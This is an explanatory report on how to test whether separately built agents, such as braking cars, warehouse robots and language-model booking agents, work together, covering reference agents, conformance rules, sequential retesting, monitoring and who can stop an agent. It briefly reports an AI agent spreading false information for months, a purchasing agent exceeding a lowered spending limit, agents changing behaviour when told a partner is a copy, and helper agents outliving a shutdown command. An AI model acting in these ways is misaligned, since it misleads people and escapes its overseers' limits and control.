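| 5 and 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 |

Rule 1 is compatible with fewer of the other rules than rule 2 is, but it leaves only the set of five, so every robot that passes with rules 5 and 1 is future-proof. Rule 2 leaves two incompatible conventions open, so the regulator gains only rule 2 itself.

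The warehouse study also shows that a pass or fail result alone is of little use to a developer. Its simulations recorded only collisions and late arrivals. With rule 5 as the reference, all nine passing rules have the same record, but some of them would fail with each other. A sound test based on these records therefore can't admit any of the nine, including a copy of rule 5. The regulator can solve this by adding rule 1 to the reference, or it can have developers record each robot's full path, which may reveal differences between the rules.

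### What Li and colleagues leave open

A regulator choosing a reference agent would like one that leaves exactly one maximal set. In the braking model, it can find such a reference with a formula, and in the warehouse the researchers could check all 256 rules. Neither method is usually possible for more complicated agents.

The agents already on the market may also be incompatible with each other. If one fleet of delivery robots yields to the left and another to the right, the regulator can build only one of these rules into the reference agent, and the other fleet then fails a test that didn't exist when its developer built it.

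Researchers have also studied how to choose a small set of agents to represent a much larger range. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) looks for the smallest set that contains a best response to every possible teammate. For robots that keep left or right, the set needs only one of each. This set is useful for training a robot to adapt to whichever it meets. But the two robots block each other, so they can't both be reference agents in Li and colleagues' scheme. A developer might reasonably practise with the covering set and then take the official test with the reference agents.

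Identifying exactly which agents are future-proof requires knowing all the maximal sets, which are generally infeasible to compute. A practical test would have to reject any agent it couldn't confirm as future-proof. Li and colleagues don't say how many future-proof agents such a test would reject or how much computing it would need.

The theory assumes a fixed range of possible agents, but the range grows as companies invent new ones. Suppose better tyres raise the braking limit from 8 to 10 m/s². A new car, W, brakes at 10 m/s² after half a second. It passes with R, which stops behind it with no room to spare. Z was future-proof under the old limit, and its developer has changed nothing, but Z needs 16 metres behind W and has only 15, so they collide.

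A larger reference can protect against this. If the regulator had published both R and Y, W would have failed, because Y needs 16.25 metres and would have run into W. Z would have stayed future-proof. New kinds of agent can only shrink the set of existing agents that are future-proof, and adding to the reference can make some of them future-proof again. The regulator would need to review the reference as agents change, and each addition could cause some agents that had previously passed to fail.

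### Could reference agents work for booking agents?

Language-model agents can also settle on incompatible conventions. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) with a game in which one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can turn on a light for the other player, Bob, or leave it off. Bob then guesses the animal, and both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. They would win every time if they had agreed that a lit bulb means "cat", or that it means "dog", but they have not agreed on either.

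Alice can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal and the pair ends with 5. Either player can quit instead, which earns 1 point if Alice quits and half a point if Bob does.

The researchers had five language models write programs that could play both roles in a game, Alice and Bob. When one program played both roles, it never lost points. When Alice's program came from one model and Bob's from another, 51% of games ended with a score of zero or less. In another game, two robots had to swap places through a narrow tunnel. They failed 7% of the time when one program controlled both robots and 17% of the time when each robot's program came from a different model. Each model wrote only six programs per game, so these percentages are rough.

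Reference agents wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose the reference program always removes the wall when it plays Alice, and quits when it plays Bob and sees only a light. A program that uses the light to mean "cat" and one that uses it to mean "dog" would each score 5 points as Bob and 0.5 as Alice. If a failure is a score of zero or less, as in Hayler and colleagues' experiments, both programs pass, even though they lose 10 points every time they play each other.

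Removing the wall lowers the score, but it works without knowing the partner's convention. Similarly, a booking agent can say "Friday 13 November at 18:00" instead of "next Friday", which takes a few more words but is much harder to misunderstand.

#### A range that nobody can list

Two numbers describe a car in the braking model, and one of 256 rules describes a warehouse robot. A booking agent is harder to describe because it combines a language model with a company's instructions, tools and settings, and a salon can rewrite its agent's instructions at any time. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 products they examined let customers choose between models from different suppliers, so even a single product can be many different agents.

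Small changes to a test can change how an agent behaves. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of trials instead of about 75%. This suggests that developers shouldn't tell an agent that it is talking to a reference agent. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at the lowest setting for how much it reasons before answering, but did so in 74% of trials at the highest, so a regulator that tested only one of these settings would have learned little about the other.

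If the range includes every possible program, the definition of future-proof becomes almost useless. When a developer builds a good new assistant, someone else could write a booking agent that works perfectly with the reference agents and with copies of itself but hangs up on that assistant. The booking agent passes, so it forms a compatible set with the reference agents. The new assistant can't join that set, so it isn't future-proof. The same argument rules out any new agent that others can distinguish from the reference agents.

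This could happen in practice, because a company could have commercial reasons to block a rival's assistant. To get any guarantee, the regulator would have to exclude such agents from the range, for example with a rule that a booking agent must treat all callers alike. The guarantee would then depend on companies obeying that rule, and tests with the reference agents alone couldn't check whether they did.

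Even if restricting the messages makes the range of possible behaviour finite, that range can still be far too large to search. Suppose there are 16 slots, and agents may only propose, accept or reject one of them. That leaves 48 possible messages. An agent can answer each message with any of the 48, so there are 48⁴⁸ possible rules for the first reply alone, a number with 81 digits.

Testing works in the braking model, despite its infinitely many possible cars, because two measurable numbers determine how a car behaves with every other car. To test against a wide range of rivals, developers of booking agents would need similar measurements for each kind of failure.

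Developers may be able to rule out some failures without testing against a rival's agent. Suppose an assistant has a fixed program, separate from its language model, that counts the turns and confirms after ten. The assistant can't get stuck waiting for the other side to confirm first, as long as the booking agent accepts a confirmation. Its developer can check this by testing the counter. But the counter doesn't stop the assistant from booking the wrong Friday or disclosing a medical appointment. Each of those failures needs its own safeguard, and for many failures nobody knows of a measurement that would be enough to rule them out.

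#### Published partners and hidden ones

Reference agents can still provide evidence, even without a guarantee. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that used published partners in a similar way. Contestants developed agents for social situations such as haggling and choosing a pub, and could practise with partners the organisers provided. They submitted only the code around the language model, so that nobody could win by paying for a stronger model.

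The organisers then scored the agents in situations kept secret from the contestants, who could otherwise have designed agents to exploit the habits of the published partners. Afterwards, the five best agents played with each other. The agents had moderate success in negotiation but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

Some of the contest's scenarios placed one entrant in a group made up mostly of the organisers' agents, while others placed a few of the organisers' agents among copies of the entrant. A regulator could test booking agents both ways, because an assistant that fits in well when most of the others are reference agents might behave differently when most are copies of itself.

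A regulator could also publish ten reference callers, keep another ten secret, and then pair some of the passing agents at random and test each pair together. Failures in these tests would show that the reference callers were too weak. Testing pairs requires access to the companies' agents, so it would partly give up the advantage of using reference callers alone. But the regulator would test only some of the possible pairs, and the companies wouldn't have to give their agents to each other.

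#### Keeping the reference usable

A reference agent has to behave the same way for every developer, or a pass in March means something different from a pass in October. This is difficult if the agent runs on a model that a company hosts and can withdraw. Hayler and colleagues had to replace Grok 4.1 Fast with Grok 4.5 in a later experiment because the supplier had retired the older model, and they then had to rerun all the comparisons. A regulator could avoid this by using a model whose files it can store and run itself, or a fixed program that uses no language model.

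The most capable model may also be a poor choice of reference agent. Davidson and colleagues found that having a stronger model start a maze task before handing over to a weaker one recovered much of the performance that models lose when they collaborate. A very good reference agent might likewise guide a weak assistant through a booking that it couldn't complete with an ordinary salon's agent. The reference agents should therefore include some that are slow or unhelpful but still acceptable.

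Li and colleagues allow for random variation between runs by counting every outcome whose likelihood is above a chosen threshold, but a tester can only estimate which outcomes those are. Even thousands of problem-free calls with ten reference callers would support a claim only about those ten. Any claim about other companies' agents would depend on how well the ten represent them.

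## Common rules, retesting after updates, and who is responsible

Reference agents demonstrate a convention by example. Developers can also write the convention down as a rule and test whether each agent follows it. If the rule is good enough, any two agents that follow it won't block each other, so nobody has to test them together.

### One test per agent

A conformance test checks a single agent against a written rule. Twenty agents need 20 conformance tests, whereas testing every pair, including each agent with a copy of itself, takes 210. Adding another agent requires one more conformance test, compared with 21 more pair tests.

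The braking cars show why this can work. They drive at 10 metres per second, 10 metres apart. Suppose every car must brake at no more than 5 m/s² and stop within 20 metres. A leading car that obeys this rule covers at least 10 metres while braking, so the car behind has at least 10 + 10 = 20 metres to stop, which is enough. Each developer can test its own car against the rule on an empty track. Li and colleagues describe such rules as behavioural contracts, because each agent is guaranteed to behave in a certain way as long as the others do. One contract for self-driving cars, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, sets minimum distances from other road users under worst-case assumptions about how they move.

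A developer can test some common rules without a rival's product. Delivery robots might have to keep right when something approaches head-on, which a developer can test by pushing a trolley towards its robot. Booking agents might have to hold any time they offer for two minutes and then release it. To test this, one caller asks for a time and goes silent, while a second caller asks for the same time before and after the two minutes are up.

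A common message format can also prevent some failures. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's assistant for a flight to Sydney. The assistant passes the request on in ordinary prose, without a departure airport or travel class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the assistant has to fill in a form instead, the booking agent finds those two fields empty and asks for the missing details.

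Some rules hold however the agents behave. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares training an agent to training a driver, and shared systems outside the agent to traffic lights and roundabouts. If the salon's calendar software doesn't allow two appointments in one slot, no combination of agents can double-book it, and the tester only has to test the calendar.

Conformance tests still take many runs, because an agent may break the rule only occasionally. Suppose two agents fail together only if at least one breaks the rule. To show that a pair fails less than once in 1,000 encounters, the tester can show that each agent breaks the rule less than once in 2,000. With 97.5% confidence for each agent, and so at least 95% for the pair, this takes about 7,400 runs per agent without a violation, or 148,000 for all twenty. Testing the 210 combinations directly takes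 about 629,000 runs. The smaller number is enough only if each agent follows the rule equally well with every partner, which testers can check only by running it with different partners.

### Gaps, different readings and older agents

Keeping right doesn't help on a path that is too narrow for two robots. The rule also has to specify which robot backs up, such as the one closer to a wide spot, and what happens if both are equally close. Developers can easily miss such a gap because conformance tests cover only the rules someone wrote down, so every robot passes.

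A rule can also allow a new kind of failure. If a salon has 20 free times and 20 assistants each ask it to hold one while their users decide, the next caller hears that the salon is full, even though all the agents have followed the two-minute rule. The developers would have to limit how many holds each user can have, then test many agents at once to see whether the limit works.

Two developers can read the same rule differently. Suppose an offer expires after two minutes. The salon's booking agent sends an offer at 10:00:00 and starts counting then, but the assistant starts counting when it receives the offer three seconds later. If the assistant confirms at 10:02:01, it is on time by its own count but one second late by the salon's. Each agent may have passed a test that its own developer wrote using that developer's reading of "two minutes". Stating the exact expiry time in the offer would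 settle whose count applies. The assistant should also treat the appointment as booked only once the salon has acknowledged the confirmation.

A strict message format doesn't solve this problem because, as Reid and colleagues point out, two companies can use the same format and still mean different things by a field such as "deadline" or "authorised". They recommend that companies agree on definitions as well as fields, and that each agent send back its interpretation of the terms it has accepted before either commits. A tester can compare the two replies automatically.

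Agents already in use may not follow a new rule. If 80% of a city's robots follow it and robots meet at random, both robots follow it in only 64% of encounters. Li and colleagues similarly object that developers have to build in behavioural contracts before deployment, so the contracts don't suit agents already in use or human drivers. During the changeover, a conformance test should also check that the agent copes with partners that break the rule.

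Language-model agents add another difficulty, because their developers often give them a rule as an instruction, which may conflict with their other instructions. A salon might tell its agent to hold each offered time for two minutes and also never to turn away a regular customer. The tester has to find out what the agent does when a regular asks for a time it is holding for somebody else.

### What three existing standards test

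Other industries already have standards for testing products separately, in the hope that the products will work together. Li and colleagues compare three of these standards with their own proposal.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | An automated lane-keeping system must survive scripted manoeuvres in which another vehicle cuts in | Whether two systems that pass are safe with each other |
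| IEEE 2846-2022 | The least that a car's safety model must assume about how other road users may move | How to test the car, and what the car should do |
| The interconnection standard for small generators | How each generator responds to a standard set of grid conditions | A formal guarantee that the grid stays safe with all of them connected |

The scripted vehicle in Regulation 157 works like a reference agent, so the test has the same weakness. Cars X and Y both stopped safely with the reference car but collided with each other. Similarly, a lane-keeping system that handles every scripted cut-in may fail when another company's car cuts in differently.

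IEEE 2846 covers the assumptions a car should make. The braking model's limit of 8 m/s² on how hard any car can brake is an assumption of this kind. If X's developer had taken this limit into account, it would have known that a stopping distance of 20 metres was too long. But the standard doesn't specify whether the car should brake harder, react faster or leave a larger gap, and two developers who choose different solutions could produce cars that don't work together.

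The generator standard, which covers equipment such as rooftop solar panels, specifies how each generator must help regulate voltage and requires it to stop feeding any part of the grid that has lost its connection to the main supply. Testers check each generator separately. Li and colleagues call this approach effective in practice, though nobody has formally proved that it keeps the whole grid safe. It probably works because power engineers already know the grid's operating limits, and because generators affect each other mainly through a few measurable quantities such as voltage, which has no equivalent in a conversation between two booking agents.

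### Protocols for connecting, identifying and paying

The agent protocols in use in 2026 mostly cover how agents connect to services and identify themselves. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools such as calendars and databases. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things and shows the shop and the banks that an agent made the purchase. Reid and colleagues also describe Web Bot Auth, which agents use to identify themselves to websites.

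These protocols would help a salon know who is calling and charge a deposit, but they don't determine how long the salon should hold an appointment or which agent should confirm first. Two delivery robots with no way to communicate can't use a message protocol, so they need a rule about movement.

Chan and colleagues note that a communication protocol is useful only if both sides use the same one. A way to undo an agent's actions helps even the first company that adopts it. For example, a salon that lets customers cancel for an hour after booking can repair some mistakes even if no other salon does. Reid and colleagues warn that suppliers may adopt different standards, or implement the same standard differently, so a conformance test for a protocol should include messages from several suppliers' software.

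The US government began work on agent standards in 2026. NIST wants industry-led standards and protocols that let agents work with each other and with other digital systems. The American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three parts: support for industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, support for open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury told companies that they could take part through public comments and listening sessions, with deadlines in March and April. None of the three parts is a programme for testing different companies' agents together, although the resulting standards could make such tests easier to run.

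### Why results expire

A test result applies to the versions that took part. When one of twenty agents changes, the tester has to retest it with each of the other 19 and with a copy of itself. If every agent changes once a month, that makes 20 × 20 = 400 tests a month. There are only 210 combinations, but each pair needs a new test when either of its agents changes.

If all twenty companies released their updates on the same day, testers could retest each combination once, in 210 tests. But an urgent repair can't wait for the next release day, and several faulty versions could reach the public at the same time. A complete common rule would reduce the work to 20 conformance tests a month, whatever the release dates.

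Long tests may not finish before the next update. Two real robots need about 21 days in a warehouse to complete 2,995 ten-minute runs. If each robot's software changes every 30 days, the runs can finish between updates only if the two companies release within nine days of each other. Even then, the result is valid for at most nine days. A developer that wants this much evidence has to release less often, run several pairs of robots at once, or do most of the testing in simulation.

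The tester also needs to know when an agent has changed. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent by its instructions, its tools, its language model and settings, and the program that controls its steps. A change to any of the four can invalidate old results. The developer knows when it edits the instructions, but the model's supplier may update the model without telling anyone. One safeguard is to rerun a small set of fixed calls every day and look for sudden differences in the responses.

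Chan and colleagues suggest certificates that others can verify and the issuer can revoke. If a certificate named the versions tested, it could lapse automatically after an update. A booking agent could then ask for extra confirmation from an assistant without a valid certificate, much as a browser warns users about an insecure website.

Test results can become outdated even if neither agent changes, because the conditions they operate in can change. Reid and colleagues describe a reservation agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later, dozens of agents compete for scarce slots, expect faster replies, and have adapted their strategies.

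Reid and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed baseline as well as updating the test environment. Using both helps identify what changed. If an assistant does worse on the same fixed calls than it did last month, the assistant has probably changed. If it does equally well on those calls but fails more often with real salons, the cause is more likely to be the salons' agents or the market.

### Retesting with fewer runs

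Developers use regression tests to check whether a new version does worse than the old one. For ordinary software, they can often run each version once on the same input and compare the outputs. An agent's answers vary from run to run, so Bhardwaj compares how often each version passes.

AgentAssay gives one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. Suppose an assistant has to complete at least 85% of bookings, and it completes 45 out of 50. That is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. If it completes 180 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 85.1% to 93.4% and the assistant passes. To compare two versions, the tester also chooses the smallest drop that matters, such as ten percentage points, so that a tiny difference doesn't block a release.

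#### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

The main saving comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed. The tester compares two possibilities after every run and stops when the results clearly favour one.

Suppose the old version completed 90% of bookings and the tester wants to know whether the new one has dropped to 80%. A successful booking is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely at the 90% rate, and a failed booking is 0.2/0.1 = 2 times as likely at the 80% rate. The tester keeps a running ratio that starts at 1, dividing it by 1.125 after each success and doubling it after each failure. The tester accepts the new version if the ratio falls to 1/9.5 and rejects it if the ratio reaches 18, which keeps the chance of rejecting a good version to about 5% and the chance of accepting a worse one to about 10%.

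If every run succeeds, the tester can stop after 20 runs, because 1.125²⁰ is about 10.5. One failure halves the evidence for the new version, so the tester needs 26 runs, 25 of them successful. If the first five runs all fail, the evidence is 32 to 1 against the new version, and the tester can reject it.

Bhardwaj compared this method with a fixed 100 runs, using four language models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks. The sequential test needed 22 runs each time, a saving of 78%. However, every model passed every run, and Bhardwaj did not test a deliberately worsened version. The number of runs probably never varied because a series with no failures always reaches the limit at the same point. The experiment shows how quickly the method accepts an agent that never fails, but not how well it detects a faulty update or how many runs it needs when some fail.

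Bhardwaj also turns each run into a behavioural fingerprint, a short list of numbers based on features such as which tools the agent used and how many steps it took. This method detected differences in behaviour 86% of the time, while counting passes detected none. But since the pass rates never changed, the differences may have been harmless. A developer could sensibly treat a changed fingerprint as a reason to retest the agent with its partners, but not as proof of a fault.

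The paper's largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing stored records of earlier runs instead of doing new ones, but a new version has no earlier runs to analyse. Bhardwaj acknowledges this and notes that the developer can at least reuse the old version's results for comparison. When agents are tested in pairs, this comparison works only if the partner hasn't changed in the meantime.

#### Applying the method to pairs

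Bhardwaj leaves testing interactions between agents as an open problem. The sequential test needs only independent pass-or-fail results, so a tester can treat a whole encounter between agents as one run. If nothing failed, 400 combination tests at 20 runs each would take 8,000 runs a month, compared with 40,000 at 100 runs each.

The method saves much less when failures are rare. Suppose a pair used to fail once in 10,000 encounters and the tester wants to know whether it now fails once in 1,000. Each clean run is then very weak evidence, so the same limits require about 2,500 of them. For all 400 tests, that comes to a million runs a month. A developer can use the short test to catch large faults before release, but has to find rare ones in other ways, such as deliberately creating unusual conditions or monitoring the agents in use.

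### What monitoring can catch

Monitoring after release covers the situations agents actually encounter, including ones no tester thought of. It also detects changes a developer can't test in advance, such as a rival's unannounced update.

Finding failures in live use works best for agents that meet often. If two popular agents handle 10,000 calls a day with each other and fail once in 1,000, their developers can find about ten failures in a day. If two makes of delivery robot meet five times a day and fail at the same rate, they will get stuck about once every 200 days. If both are updated monthly, each will change at least six times between failures.

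Bhardwaj objects to relying on monitoring alone because it detects a fault only after the fault has affected users. Companies also often choose their alarm levels by rule of thumb. A developer can limit the harm by releasing a new version to 1% of users first, but it then has only a hundredth as many encounters to learn from.

Each company normally sees only its own side of an encounter. When two booking agents keep asking each other to confirm until one hangs up, neither company's record of the call shows an obvious fault. The companies need to match their records to find the problem. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log in which each participant signs its own entries, along with a common way to identify agents. A signature prevents a company from later denying that it made an entry, though it doesn't prove that the entry is true.

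Some failures are visible only across a whole market. A marketplace owner can see that many sellers' prices rise together, while each seller sees only that its own agent is making more money. Sellers also have little reason to report this, because buyers pay the higher prices.

Monitoring can produce more alerts than people can check. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who approve one request after another may stop examining them carefully. A company can measure this by adding known failures to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they miss four of ten planted double bookings, they are probably missing many real ones too.

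### Who can assemble a test and stop an agent

The three tiers of governance that Reid and colleagues distinguish determine who has the power to run a joint test or end a failure.

| Who governs the agents | Who can assemble a joint test | Who can stop an agent | What remains unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | That organisation | That organisation | Agents from outside that unexpectedly join in |
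| Several organisations under shared rules | The group or platform, if its rules require members to take part | Each developer; the platform can also exclude an agent | Failures between agents that both follow the rules, unless the rules say who repairs them |
| Nobody | Only companies that volunteer | Each developer, for its own agents | Identifying every agent, watching the whole population and halting a failure that spreads |

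#### One organisation

A company that runs all the robots in its warehouse can test them together, read every log and switch them off, but it still has to make sure its stop command works. If one agent has started others to help with a task, they may keep running after the first one stops. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown command on to the helper agents and giving each a time limit in case the command never arrives.

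A company can also misjudge which tier it is in. A salon that has tested every agent on its own phone line may believe it controls the whole system, but when a customer's AI assistant calls, the interaction includes an agent the salon doesn't control. The same thing happens to any business that built its service for human callers.

#### Several organisations

Reid and colleagues compare shared rules for agents to the rules for international flights. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries work within a common framework. An online marketplace can provide a similar framework for agents if its terms require every seller to bring its agent to a shared test environment, take part in joint tests and report failures. Without such terms, each company has to build imitations of the others' agents.

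A platform can also exclude an agent. AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work in a shared digital environment, removed OpenAI's o3 after it had spread false information for months. The removal protected the other agents there, but the organisers had no power over o3 anywhere else.

Stopping an agent may not undo what it has already agreed to. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checks its limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The seller's agent has done nothing wrong, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A joint test should therefore include a change of limit halfway through the negotiation. The marketplace could also require a cooling-off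 period before a deal becomes final.

#### Nobody

When a customer's AI assistant phones a salon's AI agent, the companies behind the two agents may have no agreement with each other. Each company can stop its own agent or refuse to deal with the other's, but it can't make the other company take part in a test, and it may not know the other agent exists until the call.

Excluding a badly behaved agent is also difficult if it can return under another name. Reid and colleagues say that the technical standards for identifying agents are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues the identities. They see a similar gap in responding to failures that spread through services many companies share. Stock exchanges can halt trading, but nobody has brought together the operators of different agent platforms to arrange a common halt, and it is unclear whether an operator that triggered one would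 have legal protection.

### Should developers, platforms or regulators test?

Developers can test most often and fix the problems they find. They know when their own agent has changed, and they can hold back a version that fails. But they usually don't have their rivals' agents to test against, and they have little incentive to look for harm that falls on someone else.

A platform owner can see both sides of an encounter, make testing a condition of entry, and test agents in the system they will use. However, a marketplace that earns a commission on every sale may hesitate to exclude a busy seller, and one that offers its own agents would be judging its competitors. Many encounters have no obvious platform. When delivery robots meet on a pavement, the closest equivalent to a platform owner is a city that requires permits for them, since it could make a joint test part of the permit.

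A regulator can act for bystanders and require companies to take part. It could also publish reference agents, investigate incidents and test a random sample of pairs. The main objection is that it would struggle to keep up. A regulator that ran all 400 combination tests each month would either delay updates, including urgent repairs, or approve versions that were already out of date. Li and colleagues also assume that companies keep their designs confidential and that regulators have no right to approve them in advance. A regulator's powers also usually end at the border, while a software agent can call from anywhere.

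The work can be divided to suit these strengths. Developers can run the conformance test for every version, since only they can run it before each release. Platforms can test the most common pairs and match the records from both sides. Regulators can check a sample of the developers' results and collect reports of failures, without having to approve every update.

Even with that division, someone still has to maintain the rule. If two robots keep right and still get stuck, neither developer has broken the rule, and each can reasonably refuse to change its robot. The body that wrote the rule then has to revise it, and all twenty developers have to test their agents again.
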